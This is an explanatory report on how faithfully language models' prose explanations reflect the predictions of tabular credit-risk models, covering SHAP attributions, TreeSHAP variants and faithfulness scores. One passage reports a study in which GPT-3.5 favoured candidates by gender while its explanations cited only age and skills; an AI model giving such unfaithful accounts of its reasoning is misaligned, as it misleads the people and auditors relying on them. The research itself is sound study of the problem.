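# Faithfulness of language models' text explanations for the predictions of non-linear tabular models

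## The predictor, the language model and what a faithful explanation is

A lender usually stores a loan application as one row of a table, with a column for each fact about the applicant. These facts are called features. A statistical model trained on past loans with known outcomes uses the row to estimate the probability that the applicant will default. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can then write a paragraph explaining the reasons for the estimate to a loan officer, an auditor or the applicant. Hospitals and insurers that make predictions from tables can do the same. In each case, it matters whether the reasons in the paragraph are the ones that determined the prediction.

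Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, print a row from the records of the US online lender LendingClub. The applicant rents a home in California, earns $30,000 a year and wants to borrow $2,000 for a vacation, over 36 monthly payments of $66.16. The applicant has a credit score between 680 and 684 and already uses 75.3% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The full row has 24 features. Suppose a model returns a default probability of 0.18 for this row. Another model could return the same probability but calculate it differently, so an explanation that is right for one model may be wrong for the other.

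### Three kinds of predictor

The word "predictor" here always means the tabular model whose output needs explaining, never the language model. The simplest predictor in common use for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature value by a fixed weight and adds up the products and a constant:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the feature values and the β's are weights learned from past loans. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which expresses the same probability on another scale. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and 0.18 to about −1.5. The model is linear in the sense that each feature adds its own term to the sum, and no other feature can change that term. Raising credit use by ten percentage points, for example, shifts the log-odds by the same amount for a rich applicant as for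 a poor one.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each row of data. For example, a tree might first test whether an applicant uses more than 70% of the available credit and, only if so, whether the applicant earns less than $40,000. Each series of tests ends in a leaf, which holds the predicted number for every row that reaches it. The prediction therefore changes in steps. Raising credit use from 69% to 71% can change it a lot, but a further rise to 95% has no effect. In this tree, income affects the prediction only for applicants who use more than 70% of their credit. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

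Gradient boosting combines many small trees. It starts from a constant guess, fits a small tree to the errors, adds a scaled-down version of that tree to the guess, and fits the next tree to the remaining errors. After a hundred rounds or more, the prediction for an applicant is the starting constant plus the scaled value of the leaf the applicant lands in on each tree. For a default model, this sum is again on the log-odds scale. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the widely used implementations. A person can follow one small tree by eye but can't follow the sum of a hundred, which can contain interactions that nobody designed or looked for.

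Lenders accept this because boosted trees predict well and train fast. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets and found that the trees performed better overall. Two of its results suggest why. When the researchers smoothed the outcome in the training data, removing its sharp jumps, the trees became markedly less accurate but the neural networks hardly changed, so the trees had been learning real jumps. Tables also tend to contain many columns of little use, which reduced the accuracy of standard neural networks more than that of trees.

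That lead has since narrowed. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a near-tie on 1,815 datasets among boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN, a "tabular foundation model", meaning a network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. Boosted trees trained much faster than the neural networks and did relatively well where feature values were heavily skewed. According to *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets, tabular foundation models now match or beat the older methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned boosted trees and neural networks still lead on larger tables, and on tasks where the new cases come from groups, such as hospitals, that are absent from the training data.

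Financial firms also favour gradient boosting. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the answers of 118 firms to a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported uses of AI, followed by transformer-based models, the family that includes today's language models, with 10%.

### From a prediction to a paragraph

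A post-hoc explanation is an explanation of an existing model that was not built to be readable. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025), in *LLMs for Explainable AI*, separate global explanations, which describe how a model behaves overall, from local ones, which concern a single prediction. A rejected applicant needs a local explanation, because credit use can matter a great deal across all borrowers and still have played almost no part in this decision.

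The usual local explanation for a tabular predictor is an attribution, which gives each feature a signed number for how far it moved this prediction from a baseline, such as the average prediction. For boosted trees, these numbers are commonly SHAP values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. In the Bank of England survey, 64% of the firms using AI used SHAP values. In an invented example, the average applicant has log-odds of −1.8, a default probability of about 0.14, and the California applicant's −1.5 breaks down as follows.

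| Feature | Value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Loan purpose | Vacation | +0.35 |
| State | California | +0.20 |
| Loan amount | $2,000 | −0.20 |
| Credit score | 680–684 | −0.08 |
| Annual income | $30,000 | +0.05 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | 75.3% | +0.02 |
| All other features together | | −0.04 |

The contributions add up to +0.30, the difference between −1.8 and −1.5. The reference attribution is the attribution that comes from the predictor itself and serves as the standard for judging a text. A narrative is a language model's prose explanation of one prediction. A good narrative for this applicant would say that the loan's purpose and the applicant's state of residence raised the estimated risk most, and that the small size of the loan lowered it.

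### Faithful and plausible

Now take a different narrative for the same applicant:

> The estimated risk is above average mainly because the applicant already uses three quarters of the available credit. A modest credit score and an income of $30,000 add to the risk, since they leave little room for another monthly payment.

This explanation is wrong about the predictor in the table nearly throughout. Credit use contributed next to nothing, the credit score lowered the estimate, and the two features with the most influence are missing. A loan officer would probably still find the explanation plausible, because each figure is correct and lenders do worry about each of the reasons it gives. An applicant who trusted it might pay down a credit card, apply again and get almost the same score, and an auditor would not learn from it that the model gives applicants a worse score for living in California.

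Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined this distinction in the way that much later work does. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. Its explanations can be plausible without any guarantee of faithfulness, and the setup is close to the subject of this report. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge would trust it without good reason. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*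 (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

Asking people whether an explanation is good measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out user performance as a test. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights words and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The known correct answer can't be used to test faithfulness either, because some features moved the predictor's output even when it got a case wrong, and a faithful explanation has to report those features.

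Faithfulness therefore has to be measured against a substitute for the model's actual workings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that researchers rely on various indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can differ from one task or model to the next. Studies of narratives about tabular predictors usually adopt a narrower definition, under which a narrative is faithful if it matches the reference attribution. This makes faithfulness measurable, but an attribution is itself a simplification of the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that methods which score the parts of an input by importance assume that the parts contribute independently. Logistic regression meets that assumption on the log-odds scale, but boosted trees violate it wherever they contain an interaction.

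Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for its purpose. The paragraph about credit use would fail by any such standard. A paragraph that named the loan purpose and the loan amount but left out the state would be partly faithful, and whether that was enough would depend on the reader.

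### What the language model has to work with

A language model could have either of two jobs when it writes the paragraph about credit use, depending on what is in its prompt, the text it receives as input.

A narrator is a language model that puts the reference attribution into words. Its prompt contains the features' contributions, or at least the order of the features, and often the applicant's values and the predicted probability. Because the prompt includes all the information about what drove the prediction, the narrator's mistakes are errors of reporting, such as dropping a feature, reversing the sign of a contribution or adding a cause that is not in the attribution. Geng and colleagues call this role the "translator" and test a simplified form of it, in which the language model gets a list of feature names in order of importance and has to return the list unchanged.

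An unaided explainer has to infer the important features without seeing the attribution for the case. In the simplest version, it gets the applicant's row, the predicted probability and perhaps the type of predictor. Geng and colleagues, who call it the "autonomous explainer", instruct the language model to act as an expert credit analyst and name the features that most likely contributed. The prompt doesn't include the predictor's weights or trees, or any past loans, so the language model has to rely on what it learned about lending from its training text. It can easily produce plausible reasons from that knowledge. The paragraph about credit use might have been right if the predictor had relied on the same things as a textbook on credit risk.

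Examples in the prompt can help an unaided explainer. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Zero-shot prompting uses only instructions, and few-shot prompting adds a small number of worked examples, or demonstrations. Here, a demonstration is another applicant's row together with the correct ranking of the features for that applicant, taken from the reference attribution. It shows the language model what form the answer should take and gives a little information about the predictor. If loan purpose ranks first for another borrower, that is a hint that the predictor gives weight to loan purpose, which general knowledge of lending might not have suggested. The language model still has to work out what the hint implies for the current applicant, whose own attribution is not in the prompt.

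### Explaining another model and explaining oneself

Most research on the faithfulness of language models' explanations deals with a different situation, in which the language model explains its own answer. For example, in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, with a line about each person's character and skills. Over 100 trials, the model picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model still picked the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

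In that setting, a "faithful" explanation names what influenced the language model itself. For each concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages, Matton and colleagues compare how much the model's answers shift when the concept changes with how often its explanations imply that the concept mattered. The more strongly these two quantities correlate across concepts, the more faithful the explanations. To measure the shift in answers, the researchers need a second language model to rewrite the questions. They also have to sample many answers and estimate the effects statistically, because the same question can produce different answers.

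In the loan applicant's case, the predictor and the language model are separate systems, and the predictor had produced its 0.18 before the language model received anything. Whether a language model has any insight into its own workings therefore makes no difference here. The predictor's owner can compute an attribution from its weights or trees, or change one entry in the row and run it again in a fraction of a second, and the same row always gives the same output. The text can therefore be checked against a firmer standard than researchers have for self-explanations. The causes of failure also differ. GPT-3.5 left out an influence on its own answer, while an unaided explainer that blames credit use is guessing about a system it has no access to. Evidence that language models misreport their own reasons is therefore very weak evidence about how well they explain a boosted-tree model's predictions.

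## How the drivers of a prediction are computed and an explanation scored against them

Researchers who judge a narrative about a tabular predictor usually compute a reference attribution from the predictor and then score the narrative against it. Both steps have several versions, and the choice of version can change which feature counts as the most important.

### Linear contributions and the choice of baseline

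Logistic regression is the easy case, because its log-odds are a constant plus one product βⱼxⱼ for each feature j. That product is the feature's contribution, and its sign shows whether the feature raises or lowers the log-odds. Geng and colleagues used these products as the reference attribution for their logistic regression. A categorical feature such as home ownership takes up several yes-or-no columns (mortgage, own, rent and others), so they added up the products for those columns to get one number for the feature.

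A product of this kind measures a feature against zero, which is often a strange point of comparison. No borrower has a credit score of zero. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP values, which measure from an average instead. For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, the SHAP value of feature j is

φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

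where x̄ⱼ is the feature's average. These centred contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's log-odds and the average log-odds. (Lundberg and Lee give the model's constant as the starting point of the sum, but with centred contributions it has to be the average output.)

The two formulas can rank the same features very differently. The next table applies both to the California applicant, using an invented logistic regression with four features.

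| Feature | Value | Average | Weight β | βx | β(x − average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 680 | 710 | −0.005 per point | −3.40 | +0.15 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | 75.3% | 50% | +0.01 per percentage point | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Annual income | $30,000 | $70,000 | −0.01 per $1,000 | −0.30 | +0.40 |
| Loan amount | $2,000 | $11,000 | +0.02 per $1,000 | +0.04 | −0.18 |

The credit score is by far the most important feature when measured from zero, and it lowers the risk. When measured from the average, it is the least important of the four and raises the risk, because 680 is a below-average score. Income moves from third place to first and changes sign. The arithmetic is right in both columns, but measuring from zero compares the applicant with an imaginary person whose features are all zero. Comparing them with the average applicant is much closer to what a loan officer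 means by "a low income counted against you".

Measuring from zero also makes the rankings for different applicants similar. In this model, credit scores between 600 and 850 give products between −3.00 and −4.25. The credit score would therefore rank first for almost every applicant, and anyone who had seen one correct ranking could guess the top of the next.

The two formulas agree if the modeller first rescales every feature to have an average of zero. Geng and colleagues describe how they cleaned and encoded their data but don't mention this rescaling. Their reference for logistic regression may therefore measure each feature's contribution from zero, while the SHAP values they used for XGBoost measure it from an average.

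*In-Context Explainers* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) used another reference for logistic regression, the weights themselves. A ranking by weight is the same for every case, so it describes the model as a whole rather than one prediction. It also depends on the features' units unless they share a common scale. Loan amount has the largest weight in the table only because it is measured in thousands of dollars. If it were measured in dollars, its weight would be 0.00002.

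### Shapley values

A boosted-tree model has no term that belongs to one feature alone. The usual method for computing each feature's contribution to a prediction comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Imagine that someone reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Before the first one, the best available guess at the predictor's output is its average over all applicants. Revealing the income shifts the guess, and income gets credit for the shift. The same happens with every other feature, until all 24 are known and the guess equals the actual output. If the predictor contains interactions, the size of each shift depends on which features came earlier. The Shapley value therefore averages a feature's shift over every possible order:

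φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here m is the number of features, S runs through every set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v(S) is the guess when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features the formula shrinks to an average of two shifts, one for each order:

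φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

Every order starts from the average output, v(∅), and ends at the applicant's actual output, so the shifts in each order add up to the difference between the two. Their averages do too. This is the additivity property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ, where φ₀ = v(∅)

For a default model, f(x) is normally the log-odds, so a SHAP value of +0.35 means 0.35 units of log-odds. A narrative that described it as "35 percentage points" would be badly wrong.

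Lundberg and Lee also showed that no other additive attribution meets their three requirements. The first is local accuracy, and the second is that an absent feature gets zero. The third is that if the predictor changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, that feature's value doesn't fall. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this result holds for a given value function, and that the choice of function remains open.

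Interventional and conditional value functions differ in how they fill in the features that are still unknown. An interventional function takes them from other applicants' rows, even if the resulting combination makes no sense, and averages the predictor's outputs. A conditional function uses only applicants who resemble this one on the known features. In the LendingClub data, each row lists a lowest and a highest credit score for the applicant, such as 680 and 684. Suppose a predictor uses only the lowest score. The conditional function still gives the highest score credit, because a highest score of 684 implies a lowest score of about 680. The interventional function gives it exactly zero credit, which is correct if the question is what drove this predictor's output. However, it requires running the predictor on impossible rows, such as one with a lowest score of 680 and a highest of 804.

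*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". Interventional values fit the purpose here much better, since a bank that explains a score has to explain its own predictor rather than borrowers' habits.

### TreeSHAP and its two versions

With 24 features there are 16,777,216 sets S, far too many to work through for every applicant. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presented TreeSHAP, a shortcut for tree models, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) developed it further. TreeSHAP relies on the fact that a feature's SHAP value for a sum of trees is the sum of its SHAP values for the individual trees. Each tree tests only some of the features, and a feature's SHAP value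 is zero for any tree that never tests it.

TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version needs a sample of background rows, typically from the training data. It pairs the applicant with each background row in turn and works out, for each leaf, which features a mixed row must take from the applicant and which from the background row to reach it. It then averages the results over the background rows. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 of them. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this is fast. A row reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the path, so each path is a logical AND, and a short formula gives its Shapley values without searching through every set of features.

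The path-dependent version needs no background rows. When a tree tests an unknown feature, this version follows both branches and weights the two results by the number of training rows that went each way. The running time grows only with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. However, the weights depend on the order in which the tree tests the features, and that order is unrelated to the predictions.

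Filom and colleagues at the US lender Discover Financial Services built a small example of the problem. Their predictor has two correlated features, X₁ and X₂. It returns 2.03 whenever X₂ is low. When X₂ is high, it returns 1 if X₁ is low and 2 if X₁ is high. Two trees, one testing X₁ first and the other testing X₂ first, can compute this predictor with identical outputs for every row. When X₁ is low and X₂ is high, the output is 1. The average output over all cases is 1.74, so the values assigned to the two features must add up to −0.74. The values below use the proportions from the paper.

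| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests X₂ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests X₁ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

For the 27% of cases with a low X₁ and a high X₂, the path-dependent version makes X₁ nearly twice as important as X₂ in one tree and ranks X₂ above X₁ in the other. Filom and colleagues chose the proportions so that a training algorithm would be almost equally likely to produce either tree.

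If the features are independent, the path-dependent and interventional values are the same, apart from sampling error. Features of real loans aren't independent, since loan amount and monthly payment, for example, rise together. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) used XGBoost models on 96 benchmark datasets to compare a path-dependent estimate of the most important effects with an exact calculation on all the background data. The estimated importance was off by more than 30% in 33 of the datasets. With only 100 background rows and no path-dependent weights, that number fell to 9. For a model predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, the combination of age and family role had a small positive effect for husbands of prime working age in the exact calculation, but no effect in the path-dependent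 estimate.

According to Liu and colleagues, XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version. The widely used Python package for SHAP offers both versions. Geng and colleagues used that package but do not report which version produced their reference attributions, so some of the disagreement they found between language models and SHAP values could depend on a software setting. The setting probably explains little of the disagreement, because most of the errors that matter in their study are far larger than a swap of two adjacent features in the ranking. Studies that score the exact order of features should still state which version they used.

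### A worked interaction

Suppose a is 1 if a loan is for a small business and b is 1 if the borrower has applied for other credit in the past six months. Each is 1 for half the borrowers, independently of the other. A predictor adds one unit of risk only if both are 1, so f = a·b. A decision tree with two tests can compute this.

For a borrower with a = 1 and b = 1, the output is 1. If nothing is known, the average output is 0.25, because one borrower in four has both. If only a = 1 is known, the average is 0.5, because b is then 1 half of the time. The same holds if only b = 1 is known. The Shapley value of a is therefore

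φₐ = ½ (0.5 − 0.25) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.375

and b gets the same. The two values add up to 0.75, the difference between 1 and 0.25.

For a borrower with a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 0. Knowing only a = 1 still gives 0.5, but knowing only b = 0 gives 0, because the product can no longer be anything else. Now

φₐ = ½ (0.5 − 0.25) + ½ (0 − 0) = 0.125

φ_b = ½ (0 − 0.25) + ½ (0 − 0.5) = −0.375

and the sum is −0.25, as it should be. The purpose of the loan is the same for both borrowers, but its contribution is three times as large for the borrower who has applied for other credit.

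By contrast, the predictor f = 0.5a + 0.5b has no interaction. Its average output is 0.5, and learning that a = 1 raises the guess by 0.25, whatever the value of b and whether or not it is already known.

| Borrower | f = a·b: value of a | f = a·b: value of b | f = 0.5a + 0.5b: value of a | f = 0.5a + 0.5b: value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
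| a = 0, b = 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Knowing that a = 1 is enough to state a's contribution in the additive predictor, but under f = a·b the value of b is needed too. The relative importance of the two features also varies between borrowers under f = a·b. They tie for the borrower with a = b = 1, while b is three times as important as a for the borrower with a = 1 and b = 0. Under the additive predictor, they tie for every borrower.

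Liu and colleagues give a formula in which a feature's SHAP value is its main effect, plus half of each two-feature interaction that involves it, plus a third of each three-feature interaction, and so on. In the example, a = 1 has a main effect of 0.25 for both borrowers. The interaction is +0.25 when b = 1 and −0.25 when b = 0, and a gets half of it, so its SHAP value is 0.375 when b = 1 and 0.125 when b = 0. Lundberg and colleagues also developed SHAP interaction values, which list main effects and pairwise interactions separately, but the ordinary reference attribution gives only the total for each feature. It therefore can't confirm or refute a sentence such as "the business purpose mattered because the borrower had also applied for other credit".

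Splitting the credit equally seems natural to most people. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* reports a small study in which 34 participants saw a tree that estimated the risk of a disease from fever and cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the risk rose from an average of 20 to 80, and participants divided the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was 30 each. SHAP gives the same answer, which matches the example above scaled up by 80 (80 × 0.375 = 30).

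An older shortcut, the Saabas method, uses only the order in which the tree tests the features. If a tree for f = a·b tests a first, the method would assign 0.25 to a and 0.5 to b, even though both features play the same role in f. Averaging over all orders removes this arbitrary difference.

### Curves without interactions

A predictor can be non-linear in two ways, and only one of them causes the problem in the example. A feature's effect may follow a curve or a series of steps instead of a straight line. The effect may also depend on other features, which is called an interaction. Boosted trees can have steps without interactions.

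If each tree has just one test, it involves just one feature. Adding up all the trees that test credit use gives a step function of credit use, and the same goes for every other feature. The whole predictor is then

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₘ(xₘ)

where c is a constant and each g is a step function. The SHAP value of feature j is gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ over all borrowers. Suppose that one tree adds 0.10 to the log-odds above 40% credit use and another adds 0.30 above 70%, and that together they add 0.18 for the average borrower. An applicant at 75.3% gets 0.40 − 0.18 = +0.22. An applicant at 65% gets 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08. The contribution jumps at 70% and then stays flat, so it is clearly non-linear, but every applicant at 75.3% gets +0.22 regardless of income, state or anything else.

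The rank of credit use can still differ among these applicants, because it depends on the size of the other contributions. A feature with a constant contribution of +0.22 might rank first for one applicant and fifth for another. Ranks can vary in this way in logistic regression too.

Deeper trees add interactions between features, so the same software can build an additive model or one with interactions, depending on the depth setting. Explainable Boosting Machines, which are boosted models designed to be readable, train each tree on at most two features, so they contain interactions between pairs but none among three or more. XGBoost allows six successive tests by default, so a single leaf can depend on up to six features. With 24 features, an additive model has 24 curves to learn, while a model with interactions also has 276 possible pairs, before counting larger groups.

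An ordinary XGBoost model differs from logistic regression in having both steps and interactions between features. If language models explain the XGBoost model less well, either or both could be responsible. A boosted model whose trees each make only one split would separate the two possible causes, because it has steps but no interactions.

A linear model isn't always simpler to explain than a non-linear one. Lundberg and colleagues simulated deaths that depended only on age and body mass index, and made the effect of body mass index increasingly non-linear. Logistic regression couldn't fit this effect and began to give weight to irrelevant features. Boosted trees gave those features less weight. A faithful explanation of the logistic regression would have to mention the irrelevant features, because they affected its output.

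### Scores for a ranked list

The simplest way to test an explanation against the reference attribution is to check whether it identifies the right features. Researchers normally rank features by the absolute size of their contributions, so a feature that lowered the risk can come first. A rejected credit applicant needs a slightly different list. Filom and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision, and a feature that helped the applicant can't be one of them.

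Geng and colleagues measured the share of the top K features that an explanation and the reference have in common:

Overlap@K = (number of features in both top-K lists) / K

Kroeger and colleagues call the same quantity feature agreement. A score of 1 means that the two lists contain the same features, in any order. If an explanation picks K of m features at random, its expected score is K/m, because each pick has a K/m chance of being in the reference list. For the top 4 of 24 features, this is 4/24, or 0.167, and 54% of random four-feature lists contain at least one correct feature.

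The chance level rises with K, from 0.208 for the top 5 to 0.417 for the top 10 and 0.833 for the top 20. At K = 20 the score can't fall below 0.80, because two lists of 20 out of 24 features have at least 16 in common. A score of 0.85 at K = 20 would therefore be almost no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Even K/m can be too low a baseline. It assumes that every feature is equally likely to be in the reference list, but in many predictors the same few features rank highest in most cases. An explainer that always named those features, without looking at the applicant, could score far above K/m. The average score of the best fixed list is therefore a better baseline for testing whether an explanation responds to the individual case. Near-duplicate features can also distort scores. The lowest and highest credit scores in the LendingClub data carry almost the same information, but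 a language model that names only one of them loses a point, even though the difference wouldn't matter to a borrower.

Overlap ignores order. Kendall's tau measures it by looking at pairs of features:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to +1 for an identical one, and random orders average 0. Geng and colleagues computed it only over the features that appear in both top-K lists, so it becomes erratic when the lists share few features. With two shared features there is only one pair, so tau must be −1 or +1, and with fewer than two it is undefined. When overlap is low, a high tau shows only that the explanation put a couple of features in the right order.

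Prose makes more claims than a list. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, therefore check three things about each feature in a narrative, after a second language model has extracted the claims from the text. Rank agreement is the share of features with the correct position in the order of importance. Sign agreement is the share with the correct direction, up or down. Value agreement is the share with the correct feature value, such as an income of $30,000 (the value in the applicant's row, not the SHAP value). All three use the same formula:

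agreement = (number of correct claims) / (number of claims made)

Value agreement leaves out any feature whose value isn't stated in the narrative, because the researchers let the language model decide which values to mention. A feature that doesn't exist in the data is also left out, so inventing one doesn't lower these scores.

### One explanation, five scores

Here is an invented explanation for the California applicant, whose reference attribution under a boosted-tree predictor appeared in the previous section:

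> The estimated risk is above average mainly because the loan is for a vacation. The small loan of $2,000 lowered the estimate, and so did living in California. Using 73.5% of the available credit added some risk.

The reference order was loan purpose (+0.35), state (+0.20), loan amount (−0.20), credit score (−0.08), income (+0.05) and credit use (+0.02). This example assumes that the state ranks just ahead of the loan amount before rounding, and that no other feature contributes more than 0.01 in either direction. The explanation puts purpose first, followed by loan amount, state and credit use. It gets the state's direction wrong and gives the applicant's credit use as 73.5% instead of 75.3%. The last column gives the expected score for four features picked at random from 24, with a coin toss for each direction.

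| Measure | Calculation | Score | Random answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap@4 | 3 of 4 features shared | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Kendall's tau | (2 − 1) / 3 pairs | 0.33 | 0 |
| Rank agreement | 1 of 4 positions correct | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Sign agreement | 3 of 4 directions correct | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Value agreement | 3 of 4 stated values correct | 0.75 | No fixed level |

The most serious error is the claim about California. The predictor gave the applicant a worse score for living there, but an auditor who read the explanation would believe the opposite. Correcting this error would not change Overlap@4, Kendall's tau, rank agreement or value agreement. It would raise sign agreement to 1, but correcting a sign error about a feature that hardly mattered would raise it by just as much.

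Overlap@4 also gives every place in the list the same weight. The explanation left out the credit score, which contributed −0.08, but Overlap@4 would still have been 0.75 if it had left out the loan purpose instead, which contributed +0.35. Rank agreement, by contrast, is too strict about small differences. Two of its three errors come from swapping the state and the loan amount, whose contributions are almost the same size, so a reader would lose very little from the swap. Weighting each error by the size of the contribution would help with both problems, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention weights as a possible extension.

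Value agreement would rise from 0.75 to 1 if the writer removed the figure of 73.5%. Omissions can raise all three agreement scores, because these scores count only the features that a narrative mentions. A narrative with one sentence about the loan's purpose could get full marks on all three but would get only 0.25 on Overlap@4, which is a good reason to report an agreement score together with an overlap score. Correct values are also weak evidence of faithfulness, since the misleading paragraph about credit use in the previous section had them too.

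None of the five scores measures how much emphasis a narrative gives each feature. A narrative could call both the loan purpose and the loan amount slight influences, and the scores would not change as long as the order and signs were right. Using any of the five also means assuming that the reference attribution is correct. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state this assumption openly, and critics of SHAP dispute it.

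### Scores without a reference ranking

Researchers can avoid the reference attribution by testing an explanation on the predictor directly. If the named features really drove the output, then changing them should change the output a lot, and changing the others should change it little. Kroeger and colleagues used two scores of this kind for neural networks, which have no simple weights to compare with:

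PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, with random noise added to the features that the explanation names

PGU = average of |f(x) − f(x″)|, with random noise added to all the other features

PGI is the prediction gap on important features, and PGU is the prediction gap on unimportant features. f is the predicted probability, x is the original row, and x′ and x″ are the altered rows. The noise comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. Kroeger and colleagues computed the scores for the top one, two and three features and combined the results.

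These scores are computed from the predictor itself rather than a summary of it, so a wrong choice of SHAP version can't affect them. But they don't measure the direction of a feature's effect or the order of the named features, and they have no general chance level like K/m. A PGI of 0.05 might be excellent for a predictor whose output barely changes when its inputs do and poor for a sensitive one, so it needs to be compared with the PGI of randomly chosen features on the same cases.

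Adding noise also causes problems with boosted trees. Suppose the only relevant test on credit use is at 70% and the applicant is at 75.3%. Noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point will almost never push the applicant below 70%, so the output won't change and credit use will look irrelevant, even though being above the threshold may have raised the score considerably. Larger noise would cross the threshold but could also produce unrealistic borrowers. Random numbers can't be added to categories such as state or loan purpose, so the researcher has to substitute another category.

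The method used to alter a feature can favour one kind of explanation over another. When Lundberg and colleagues compared attribution methods on 21 measures, they hid features by substituting the average, drawing values at random, or filling in likely values given the other features. They warn that filling in likely values keeps the rows realistic but favours methods that credit correlated features.

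Interactions can also make a perturbation score disagree with SHAP when both calculations are correct. For the borrower with a = 1 and b = 0 under f = a·b, changing a to 0 leaves the output at 0, while changing b to 1 raises it to 1. An explanation that named only a would therefore get no credit in a perturbation test, yet the SHAP value of a is +0.125 because SHAP also counts the order in which a becomes known before b. For the additive predictor f = 0.5a + 0.5b, changing either feature moves the output by 0.5, and both methods give the two features equal importance.

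## Explanations written without access to the model's attributions

Without attributions, a language model has to name the features behind a prediction using only one row of a table and the predictor's output for that row. This is rarely enough information. For example, a table might have two independent binary features, each equal to 1 in half of all cases. The predictor f = x₁ copies the first feature, and g = x₂ copies the second. Both output 1 for the row (1, 1), so the row and output don't show which feature determined the prediction.

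| Predictor | Output at (1, 1) | Average output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| g = x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

A prompt about f would contain the same row and output as a prompt about g, but the correct explanations have nothing in common. If a language model names x₁ with probability p, it is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, so its average over the two is 0.5 for any p. A more capable language model would also average 0.5, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two predictors. Adding the type of predictor wouldn't help, since both are linear.

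One more output, at (0, 1), would distinguish f from g, because f returns 0 there and g returns 1. If a predictor copied one of 24 yes-or-no features, five well-chosen rows would be enough to identify that feature, because each output can rule out about half of the remaining candidates. A boosted-tree model has many steps and interactions, so identifying it takes far more rows.

Without the tabular model's attributions, the language model has to rely on its knowledge of the domain, and can at best name the features that usually matter in models of this kind. This works when the tabular model is typical, but an auditor is mostly looking for unusual behavior.

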